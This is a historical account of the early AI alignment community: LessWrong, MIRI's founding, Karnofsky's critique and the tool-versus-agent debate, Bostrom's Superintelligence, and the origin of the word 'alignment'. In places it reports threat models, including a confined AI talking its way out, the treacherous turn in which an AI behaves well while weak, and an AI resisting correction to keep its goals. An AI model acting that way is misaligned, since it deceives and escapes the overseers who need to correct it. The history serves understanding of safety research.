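In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved his writing to a new forum, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. LessWrong ran on a modified version of Reddit's code. Members could vote each post and comment up or down, and the votes an author received added up to a score called karma. On the earlier mailing lists, every subscriber received every message, and only a moderator could do much about bad ones.

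Comments stayed attached to the post they answered, so a newcomer could reply to an argument years later where it was first made. The site also hosted copies of the Sequences and a wiki that explained terms. SL4's members had wanted something like this. However, voting can reward agreement as well as quality, and critics have often called the community closed. The Alignment Forum, a later site for technical research, shares LessWrong's software.

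LessWrong surveyed its readers, so its growth is easier to follow than that of the mailing lists. *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey* reports 166 responses in 2009, 1,090 in 2011, 1,195 in 2012 and 3,083 in 2016. These figures count only the readers who chose to respond, not the whole readership.

*2011 Survey Results* (Alexander, 2011) describes LessWrong's users. Their average age was 27, 89 percent were male and 43 percent were students. About a third were computer scientists, but only 43 people worked in AI. Asked which catastrophe they feared most, 16.5 percent chose unfriendly AI, slightly fewer than chose an engineered pandemic. So the forum was not mainly made up of people worried about AI. But users who had been there longer, had more karma and had read more of the Sequences were more likely to choose AI. The essays may have persuaded them,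 or people who weren't persuaded may have left.

The surveys also tested whether members reasoned well. In 2011 members guessed when Isaac Newton published his *Principia* and gave their confidence that they were within 15 years. Their average confidence was 34 percent, and 42 percent of them were right. Those who were more than 50 percent confident were very well calibrated. In 2012 the question was about the birth of Thomas Bayes, the clergyman behind Bayes' theorem, and members were badly calibrated. Only 17 percent of those who felt about 50 percent sure were right, and long-standing members did no better than the rest. One question a year is a poor test, because a misleading question can fool everyone at once, but the results give little support to the idea that reading the forum made people better judges of uncertain things.

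### How readers became researchers

LessWrong readers could get involved most directly by living and working with the Singularity Institute. Fifteen did so in the summer of 2009, sharing a large house in Santa Clara, California. That winter, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (Salamon, 2009) invited more. Anna Salamon, who ran the programme, told readers not to rule themselves out, because "that kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it". The institute offered a room, food and, if necessary, airfare, but no pay. Visitors could work on decision theory, write academic papers on questions such as takeoff speed, or improve the forum's wiki.

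An older recruiting document by Yudkowsky warned that even the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, and several readers said it had put them off. Yudkowsky conceded that Salamon could work with a much wider range of people than he could. One participant, a software developer from Sweden, had worried that he wasn't talented enough, but he spent five weeks of his holiday at the house. He worked on a forecasting tool, some papers and the website for the institute's conference. He later returned and looked for a programming job nearby, partly so he could donate some of his salary.

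Other readers started with puzzles on the forum itself. A favourite was Newcomb's problem, which involves a very reliable predictor and two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only box B, and nothing otherwise. The prediction is already made, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking box B alone. But players who take both usually leave with $1,000, and those who take only box B usually leave with $1 million. In the 2012 survey, 726 people chose only box B and 78 chose both.

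Newcomb's problem matters for AI because one program can read or copy another, and so predict it in a way that people can't predict each other. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed an "updateless" decision theory on LessWrong. An agent following it picks the best rule for responding to whatever information it might receive and sticks to that rule, rather than picking the best action once the information arrives. In Newcomb's problem the best rule is to take one box, because the predictor responds to the rule.

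Yudkowsky was also working on how an AI could rewrite itself without changing its goals. He argued informally that it would try to keep them, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. This was hard to formalize. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that changes itself only when it can prove the change is safe will therefore have trouble proving that a successor with the same rules of proof is safe.

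These problems gave the field questions precise enough for a stranger to continue someone else's work. It had lacked such questions since Wiener. Benja Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire worked on the problems on the forum and later became paid researchers at the institute. The problems were less useful as a guide to the AI that companies built, since a neural network doesn't prove theorems before its training changes it.

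Readers also met in person. In 2011, 231 survey respondents said they had been to a LessWrong meetup, and a year later 320 did. In 2012 Salamon, Julia Galef and others set up the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught reasoning techniques at multi-day workshops. When it tried to measure whether the teaching worked, Gordon Worley, the early SL4 member, volunteered for a study and was assigned to the control group. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* he reports that he has avoided the workshops ever since so as not to spoil the results.

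Yudkowsky also drew readers to LessWrong with a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he began publishing free online in instalments in 2010. In his version, a scientist raises Harry, who runs experiments on magic when he arrives at school. In the 2011 survey, 18 percent of respondents had found LessWrong through the novel, compared with 11 percent through friends. The novel's share rose to 22 percent in 2012, when 659 respondents had read every chapter published by then and 306 had read nearly all of the Sequences.

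Some of these readers went into effective altruism instead of AI research. *A taxonomy of EA origin stories* cites a survey of effective altruists in which 257 people had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, more than through any other source.

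## GiveWell's review of the Singularity Institute and the start of MIRI

By 2010 the Singularity Institute had readers, volunteers and donors, but most of its serious critics were futurists who had been arguing with Yudkowsky for years. GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities for donors, had no such history with the institute. People kept asking GiveWell whether the institute deserved their money, so Holden Karnofsky, a former hedge fund analyst who had co-founded GiveWell in 2007, looked into it. His 2012 review was the first thorough evaluation of the institute by an outsider.

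### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who had ties to the institute, had raised one of the same questions two years earlier. In 2008 the institute had helped pay for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. He held the title of director of research but directed only OpenCog. His relationship with the institute faded after Michael Vassar took over the leadership from Tyler Emerson.

In October 2010 Goertzel wrote *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, an essay that IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, republished. The scary idea was that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a proof that it is safe will very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel agreed that this could happen. But he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument that it was likely, so he put one together himself:

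1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI that starts with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything but a provably Friendly AI will probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

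Goertzel found the first premise plausible and doubted the rest. He thought human values were fairly robust because they had already survived a lot of change. He expected gradual progress until an AGI had clearly shown the intelligence of a very clever human, and a hard takeoff, if one came at all, only after that. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a physical computer depends on the laws of physics, which physicists keep revising, and nobody knew how to turn the everyday idea of safety into a precise goal.

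The first premise is weaker than Goertzel allowed, because nobody builds an AI by picking a mind at random. But even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would be reason enough to look for a safer design, and Goertzel admitted that he had no strong sense of the odds.

Goertzel still wanted to start with young AIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment before humanity decided whether to go further. This plan is closer to what AI companies later did than anything the institute proposed. But it is still open to Yudkowsky's 2003 objection that a weak AI may behave well only because it has to. Bostrom later published a fuller version of the argument Goertzel had asked for, and Goertzel (2015) responded to that too in *Superintelligence*.

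### A call with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky took the subject seriously, but he didn't think the institute was a good place to give money. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion.

In May 2011 Karnofsky put his doubts to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype and who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published their phone call and six weeks of follow-up emails. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call.

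Karnofsky compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster at a double-digit percentage, so he felt like someone trying to defuse a bomb. Doing nothing seemed much worse to him than starting too early. Amodei said there might be no bomb, or one that looked quite different from what they imagined, in which case their attempts to defuse it might set it off.

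In the emails, Karnofsky described an AGI that would work like Google Maps:

1. The program works out what the user wants.
2. It goes through the possible actions and predicts the result of each one from a fixed set of data.
3. It scores each result by how well it fits what the user wants.
4. It displays the best action, with its likely consequences, and stops.

Karnofsky saw no reason why a much more intelligent program should behave differently from Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn pointed out that somebody could easily make such a program act on its answers. A trivial "master" program could repeatedly query it for the data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send that data. Karnofsky agreed that the system would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about a person using it to take over the world. He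 thought research on Friendliness wouldn't help with that, since a greedy user would ignore it.

Tallinn also asked what would stop the program from doing harm while it worked on a very hard mathematical problem, as the AI does in Yudkowsky's Riemann hypothesis example. Karnofsky never described a mechanism that would prevent this. He thought of prediction as a calculation like any other, with no more power to interfere in the world than a spreadsheet.

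By June, Tallinn thought that Karnofsky's position depended on three assumptions: that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind. Even if each were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, there would be only about a 51 percent chance that all three were true. Karnofsky said this wasn't quite his view. He thought it more likely that specialised AI would make the institute's work obsolete before any AGI existed, or that the whole discussion would look silly in fifty years.

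One of his reasons was that people write superhuman programs themselves, and that programs rarely teach themselves from the rules alone. This was a fair description of chess programs in 2011, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

### Would a Friendly AI be safe?

Karnofsky published his review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. He argued that the institute's work was more likely to increase the risk of catastrophe than to reduce it, though he thought it would most likely have no effect.

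Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built what it believed was a Friendly AI. In his scenario, the institute had an apparently airtight argument that the AI's goal was safe, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 percent if the institute then switched the AI on.

Karnofsky borrowed part of his reasoning from Wei Dai, who had pointed out that cryptographers sometimes prove a system secure and then discover that the proof or their definition of security is wrong. Cryptographers had been improving their methods for decades, and proving an AI safe looked harder. Karnofsky added that the programmers might specify their values correctly and find that the values themselves were disastrous, or that the goal might be fine but the AI might have a mistaken picture of the world, which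 nobody would notice until the AI had changed a great deal. He argued that the plan would place "the world's largest bet" on an untested theory, and that complicated plans usually fail when people can't test them along the way.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but argued that not trying was worse and that the objection mattered only if somebody had a safer alternative. Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a proof would guarantee safety, only that a project might succeed with the right proof and was doomed without one. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred brilliant people would miss something, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so.

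Yudkowsky was right that Karnofsky had no real argument for a figure as high as 90 percent, and Karnofsky admitted this. But Karnofsky's basic objection stands, because neither reply offers a way to test the plan before the first serious mistake becomes fatal. By January 2026, Yudkowsky himself was arguing that nobody should build a superintelligence.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought his Google Maps design was a safer alternative, and he now defined it more exactly. Both a "tool" and an "agent" begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. The tool then explains the result to the user, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action to people. A tool could even help researchers design a safe agent, and they could test their ideas with it first. Karnofsky complained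 that the institute's writers simply assumed an AGI would be an agent.

In a long reply, Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and that a program solving much harder problems would have to invent its own shortcuts. He gave the example of the Rubik's cube, where researchers spent fifteen years proving that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen finding a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. He argued that a tool that could do better would have to carry out original research and write its own software, which would make it far more than a route planner.

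He also thought the explaining step was harder than it looked. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people might have no way to check that the resulting protein would work. Asking for answers that people can understand creates new problems. In an example from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program only reports a prediction, that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient gives up and dies, so the prediction was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost.

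Yudkowsky added that plenty of software already acted without human approval, including car stability systems and programs that trade shares in microseconds. He thought it unfair to blame the institute for neglecting this proposal, because Good, Kurzweil, Hibbard and Goertzel had each favoured a different solution. Muehlhauser argued that agents are more useful than tools, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent.

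Karnofsky had expected this reply. He argued that anyone reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would also ignore safety research, so the world would need security measures to stop such people. His argument assumes that only reckless people would build agents.

AI companies began with chatbots that mostly answered questions, which supports Karnofsky's claim that a powerful AI could work as a tool. But within a few years they turned the same kind of model into agents that could use computers and finish long tasks, because customers wanted AI to do the work, as one would expect from Muehlhauser's argument.

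### Too many assumptions

Karnofsky's last objection was that the institute's scenario depended on many separate assumptions, in particular a sudden jump from specialised programs to an AGI. Without that jump, people would have better tools and much more knowledge by the time an AGI arrived, and earlier theory would be useless. He also suggested that safety might develop together with intelligence. The programmers of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could judge its intelligence only by how much it helped people, so in practice they were working on both at once. He thought there was more than a 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

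Muehlhauser replied that the case for the institute didn't depend on a hard takeoff. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks because people could copy and improve them cheaply, and that they wouldn't necessarily do what people wanted. Research could improve the odds, but some of the problems might take decades to solve, so the work should start right away. He also described how change could be sudden without self-improvement. If computers became powerful enough for AGI long before anyone worked out the software, people could go from one working program to 10 billion as fast as they could copy it.

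This is a better argument than the one Karnofsky had attacked, but it supports research on AI risk in general. It doesn't show that the institute was working on the right theory or was the right group to do the research. Karnofsky noticed this, and wrote in answer to the replies that a charity with a narrow aim can be judged by its results. One that promises to do whatever reduces AI risk, he wrote, asks donors to trust its staff, so the staff have to be very impressive.

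Both sides have turned out to be partly right. Leading AI companies now pay people to work on alignment, so the problem was relevant, but they train their models with methods that owe little to the institute's early theory. Karnofsky's guess about Siri was also good, since the feedback that makes a chatbot more helpful is also one of the main ways to make it behave as people want. However, a helpful system can still have faults that its users don't notice.

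Some of the institute's supporters also argued that even a tiny chance of saving the world would justify a donation. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both rejected this argument. Muehlhauser said the institute's case was that the chance wasn't tiny.

### Could the institute do the job?

Karnofsky was even more critical of the organisation. He said it had published a huge amount without answering his basic objections, and had few impressive endorsements. The investor Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil supported it, but he couldn't find a statement from either agreeing with its specific views. Its staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on theory. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, when its whole budget for the year was $541,080.

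Holden Karnofsky was especially bothered by the belief that the institute's people were unusually rational, because it gave them a reason to dismiss anyone who disagreed. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which might all be true without showing that the author could play. He wanted to see achievements, such as a successful business or a major prize.

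Muehlhauser answered that rationality was only a weak predictor of success, and that inheriting a billion dollars would help more. He conceded most of the other criticisms. The institute had concentrated on building a movement because a research team would need exceptional mathematicians and at least a few million dollars a year. Two former employees were responsible for the theft. The institute had won court judgments for the full amount but had so far recovered only several thousand dollars.

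He was even franker in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He had joined the staff in September 2011 with no management experience, and had solved most problems by reading expert advice and following it. When he phoned the institute's official advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either. One commenter, who had watched other small charities take years to become professional, thought this was normal.

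Karnofsky's criticism of the organisation held up better than the rest of his review, but the reforms were already under way. Muehlhauser could point to new financial controls and a strategic plan, and Karnofsky said the new leadership had made a good impression on him. He still advised donors who cared about existential risk to save their money until a better option appeared. Some readers disagreed, and two responded to Muehlhauser's reply by donating to the institute, one giving $3,000 and the other $1,100.

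### The new name

The institute held its first research workshop from 11 to 18 November 2012. According to MIRI (2013), the four participants were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They worked on the problem Löb's theorem creates for an AI that has to trust its own reasoning. They proposed having a system assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. It can do this without contradiction if it knows those probabilities only approximately, though the margin of error can be arbitrarily small.

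A month later the institute sold the Singularity Summit, the conference it had run since 2006, to Singularity University, a separate organisation. Muehlhauser told supporters in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that the movement was now large enough to supply researchers, if the institute could afford to hire them. The institute had published more than 30 research papers, and in 2013 it would spend a much larger share of its money on research.

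The two organisations had confusingly similar names, so the institute promised as part of the sale to change its own. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013, though some chronologies date the change to 2012, when the institute made the promise.

### The conversation of October 2013

Karnofsky kept talking to the institute. On 27 October 2013 he, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Amodei was by then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science there. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript of the meeting. Karnofsky began by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy, but he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

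Yudkowsky answered that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem, so MIRI would have to. He had never had much hope of going to some AGI project thirty years later with results that would make its AI safe, because the builders would need to have cared about safety from the start. Muehlhauser, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), said that the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which was very different from what MIRI would build. MIRI's plan therefore depended on a careful project finishing before all the careless ones, even though they had the easier method.

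Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might train within ten or twenty years. Nobody would understand exactly how it worked, but he doubted that this would make an AI containing it dangerous. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with learned perception if people understood the learning method. He was much more nervous about learned programs that decided how an AI should modify itself, because an error there could permanently change its goals.

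Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky relied too much on proof and too little on statistical testing. Yudkowsky said he would trust a test as long as the real cases resembled the tested ones. But a system that had worked 10,000 times in simulation might still fail the first time people used it in the real world, he argued, because the situation would be different, and becoming superintelligent would change it a great deal.

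They also returned to the idea of an AI that only answers questions. In an exchange that a reader named Brent copied to another mailing list, Amodei said that people could always shut such a system off. Yudkowsky imagined them first asking it what would happen if they did, being told that "The earth gets consumed by nanobots in 19 years," and having to decide whether to believe the answer.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

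Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky again on 16 January 2014, according to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014). By then he was interested in global catastrophic risks, a category that includes disasters humanity would survive. In 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind about AI and that reducing its risks was now one of the best philanthropic opportunities he knew of. He had already called the risks enormous in 2010, so the reversal was smaller than it may seem. Muehlhauser had left MIRI for GiveWell in 2015.

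Open Philanthropy, the funder that grew out of GiveWell's research into other causes, became one of MIRI's largest supporters. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and about $7.7 million in 2020. These three grants make up about four fifths of the $14.7 million that Open Philanthropy had given MIRI by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

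Open Philanthropy made the first grant despite strong reservations about MIRI's research, which by then followed a written agenda from 2014. It increased its support in 2017, partly because an outside machine learning expert had praised one of MIRI's results. MIRI had started to get the kind of endorsement Karnofsky had asked for in 2012. Several years later, it gave up most of this research and turned to advocacy.

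## How universities took up the problem and it was named alignment

Nick Bostrom was putting some of the mailing lists' ideas into academic papers long before MIRI had a research programme that academics would recognise. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he argued that a superintelligence's designers choose its original motives and that it might then become too powerful for anyone to correct, so the choice of its top goal was of the utmost importance. He wrote that this goal "should be friendliness", and cited Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. He also cited Yudkowsky's role-played conversations as "preliminary experimental evidence" that a confined AI could talk its way out, though there had been only two, both with volunteers. For the idea that superintelligence might arrive suddenly, he cited Vinge and the comments that Hanson had collected for the Extropians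 debate.

The paper includes the paperclip maximizer. In 1998 Bostrom had imagined a machine that turned the universe into park benches, but he couldn't see why anybody would build one. By 2003 he saw a serious risk that well-meaning programmers would make a big mistake.

He also argued that a superintelligence would keep whatever top goal it started with, a point Yudkowsky later illustrated with Gandhi and the pill. Bostrom found this reassuring, since a friendly machine would stay friendly, but an unfriendly one would resist correction for the same reason. He suggested that designers might not have to spell out the goal in full, because they could ask the machine to estimate what people would have wanted if they had thought for much longer, with better memories and more intelligence. Yudkowsky built his 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, around a similar idea.

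Bostrom ended by recommending that people build a superintelligence with great care but as soon as possible. A superintelligence that came first could protect people from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both. If, for example, nanotechnology has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence has a 30 percent chance, building superintelligence first gives a total risk of 30 percent, and building it second gives 44 percent. But this assumes that waiting doesn't make superintelligence any safer. If the extra years of research cut its risk to 10 percent, building it second gives a total risk of 28 percent, which is lower than the risk of building it first.

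### The Future of Humanity Institute

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from James Martin, a futurist who had made a fortune in technology. Anders Sandberg, the former Extropian, worked there and wrote its history after it closed. According to that history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom in its early years. Its first major project was a European Union study of the ethics of human enhancement. The staff wrote the required reports and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about more.

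The institute's researchers felt pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. The institute produced 40 journal papers on many subjects in its first twenty months.

AI became a main topic almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general, but the chapter on AI kept growing until he made it a separate book. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. It also held conferences where philosophers and futurists met AI researchers. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, was the main speaker at the September 2013 conference.

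The institute grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the second grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Much of that money went unspent because the faculty limited hiring. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds, and in late 2023 it announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames bureaucracy. He says it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after everyone had approved it. He admits that his history isn't unbiased, and the faculty might well describe these years differently.

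### What was new in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Readers of the mailing lists would have recognised most of its main arguments:

| Idea in the book | Earlier version | What Bostrom added |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal | Bostrom's park benches (1998); Yudkowsky's machine for solving the Riemann hypothesis (2001) | A general statement, with exceptions |
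| Instrumental convergence: agents with very different goals will want some of the same things | Yudkowsky's treatise (2001); a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro | A list, including survival, unchanged goals, better technology and more resources |
| Treacherous turn: an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops when it is strong | Yudkowsky's selfish AI, described to Goertzel (2003) | A name, and a warning against relying on early good behaviour |
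| Perverse instantiation: an AI achieves its stated goal in a way nobody wanted | Yudkowsky's smiley faces (2006) | A place in a longer list of ways to fail |
| Indirect normativity: people give the AI a method for finding the right goal | Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) | A comparison with rivals, such as telling the AI to do what is morally right |

Goertzel, who had known Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's work for years, concluded in his 2015 review that Yudkowsky had already put forward all of the book's big ideas, and that Bostrom had added detail and the force of a first-rate analytic philosopher. Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 *New Yorker* profile, *The Doomsday Invention*, similarly described Bostrom's contribution as bringing philosophical rigour to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic life.

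Goertzel's verdict is unfair to Bostrom on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom argued for before Yudkowsky did. In 1998 Bostrom told the Extropians that a superintelligence might know what was right without wanting to do it, while Yudkowsky expected intelligence to lead to morality. Yudkowsky later changed his mind and developed Bostrom's point much further.

The more careful wording also made the idea easier to argue with than a story about paperclips. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, credited Bostrom with formalizing the orthogonality thesis and then defended a narrower version of it. He began by showing that superintelligent agents with nearly arbitrary goals could exist, both as mathematical ideals such as AIXI and as physical machines. Good and Wiener never got this kind of follow-up. But the thesis is only about which minds are possible, and Goertzel complained that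 people often talked as if such arguments had shown that a disaster was likely.

Bostrom also tidied up the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky about speed. He wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Yudkowsky expected optimization power to rise sharply once an AI was doing the design work itself. Hanson pointed out that early work uses up the easy improvements, so recalcitrance rises too. The formula can't be used to predict which will rise faster, but it does show what the two men needed to measure.

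Bostrom called the task of keeping a superintelligence from harming its makers' interests the "control problem". He divided possible solutions into limiting what the machine can do, for instance by confining it, and shaping its goals. He thought limits could help only for a while, because a superintelligence would probably get around them.

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it. Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford thought it was ridiculous to discuss the subject so early, because he believed human-level AI was "eons away". Bostrom himself had written that many of the book's points were "probably wrong" and that he didn't know which ones.

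### From Asilomar to Puerto Rico

AI researchers had already looked at the question once. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had known I. J. Good, became president of their main professional association in 2007 and organised a panel on the long-term future of AI, which met at Asilomar in California. Khatchadourian reports that most of the participants doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and worried that talking about one would cause needless alarm. David McAllester, who led the group on long-term questions, was more cautious and didn't feel able to say that people were 99 percent certain to be safe for fifty years. The panel asked for more technical work but thought nearer-term problems deserved more attention.

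Over the next few years, large neural networks quickly got better at recognising speech and images. Russell told Khatchadourian that nearly all the colleagues he spoke to had seen advances they hadn't expected.

The physicist Max Tegmark and his colleagues at the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit near Boston, then invited leading AI researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, who had debated Karnofsky in 2011, helped pay for the meeting, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The organisers kept journalists out and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Tegmark said someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. By the time Bostrom spoke about research into the safety of superintelligence,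 Tegmark thought, people were ready to listen to one another.

After the meeting, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". A list of research priorities went with it. The Future of Life Institute also wrote a longer guide for people applying for grants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which sorted the technical work into four areas. Wiener's bottle factory can illustrate them:

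- **Verification** asks whether the builders made the system correctly. Does the factory produce bottles as its program specifies?
- **Validity** asks whether they made the right system. Did the owner really want that many bottles?
- **Security** asks how to keep intruders out. Could a competitor change the settings?
- **Control** asks whether people can fix a system they built wrongly. Can the owner stop the machines once he sees the unsold stock?

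The guide's long-term section includes topics from MIRI's new technical agenda. The acknowledgements thank MIRI, Yudkowsky and several of Bostrom's colleagues, and call Bostrom's book "seminal". Ideas from the mailing lists had therefore reached a document meant for all of AI research. But the guide also covers unemployment, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, so many researchers probably signed the letter without believing in an intelligence explosion. Bostrom told Khatchadourian he was afraid that these nearer problems would "swallow up" the longer-term ones, though he also saw the value of building bridges.

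On 15 January 2015 Musk, who would help found OpenAI later that year, gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. He pointed to the signatures and said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and policy, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015).

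That July the institute announced 37 projects, with additional money from Open Philanthropy. The grants included $136,000 for a study of how to keep weapons under human control and $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Russell and MIRI both won grants. Professors with no ties to the mailing lists could now apply for money to work on the problem, and their colleagues would be less likely to think them cranks.

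### Who named it alignment

By 2014 the problem had several names. Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" was the oldest, Bostrom had just introduced the "control problem", and others called it "AI safety".

That November, Russell wrote a short essay for the website Edge in which he called on AI researchers to stop trying to build pure intelligence and instead build intelligence that was provably aligned with human values. He called this the "value alignment problem". His argument was partly mathematical. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values when that helps the objective even slightly. For example, a system that runs a factory and has the sole objective of making as many bottles as possible will drain the town's reservoir to make one more bottle, because its objective doesn't include the water.

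A month later Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI published a research agenda with the new word in its title, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

People disagree about what happened before those two documents. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, later wrote that Russell and MIRI were both looking for a replacement for "Friendly AI" in 2014, as the field was becoming established. By his account, neither liked "control problem", Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both began to use it in public. Bensinger based this partly on a recent conversation with Yudkowsky and told readers to treat it with caution. Soares, who had skimmed Bensinger's account of MIRI's history, said that it didn't quite match his own memories.

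Another LessWrong user traced the term through published texts and concluded that Bensinger picked it up from Russell's essay, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015 and Paul Christiano was using it by 2016. In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky (2015) also credited Russell, but only with the phrase "value alignment problem". Yudkowsky took that phrase to mean one part of the larger subject.

Russell himself seems to think he didn't coin the name of the problem. A LessWrong member who had helped host an event with him asked him, and reported that he said he hadn't. There is no transcript, so it isn't clear exactly how he understood the question.

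These accounts can be reconciled. The dates of the two documents fit Bensinger's story, though they don't prove that a conversation took place. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter had already published a paper on "value alignment" between users and software agents in 2002, and MIRI's earlier papers had sometimes described an AI as aligned with human values without treating "aligned" as a technical term. Most likely Russell brought an existing phrase into the discussion, and MIRI shortened it and did most to spread it.

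Yudkowsky thought the alternative term "control problem" sounded adversarial, as if a rocket were already pointing in a bad direction and people had to wrestle with it. "Alignment" was meant to suggest aiming the rocket properly in the first place. He disliked "AI safety" because it made safety sound like a separate subject, whereas engineers have no special theory of "bridge safety" and treat staying up as part of what makes a bridge good.

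He gave no comparable reason for dropping "Friendly AI". It probably didn't help that the term belonged to one small institute and needed a capital F to show that "friendly" didn't have its usual meaning. Those drawbacks would also have made it very hard for Russell to build a university research centre around the term.

### What people meant by it

Russell and MIRI had agreed on the word "alignment", but they soon found that they meant different things by it. Bensinger thinks they had already understood "Friendly AI" differently. Russell wanted an AI that had good goals of its own and deferred to people. MIRI cared about getting good outcomes, by whatever means. Yudkowsky defined alignment as the whole subject of how to build advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world", which includes confining an AI and limiting its abilities, as well as shaping its goals.

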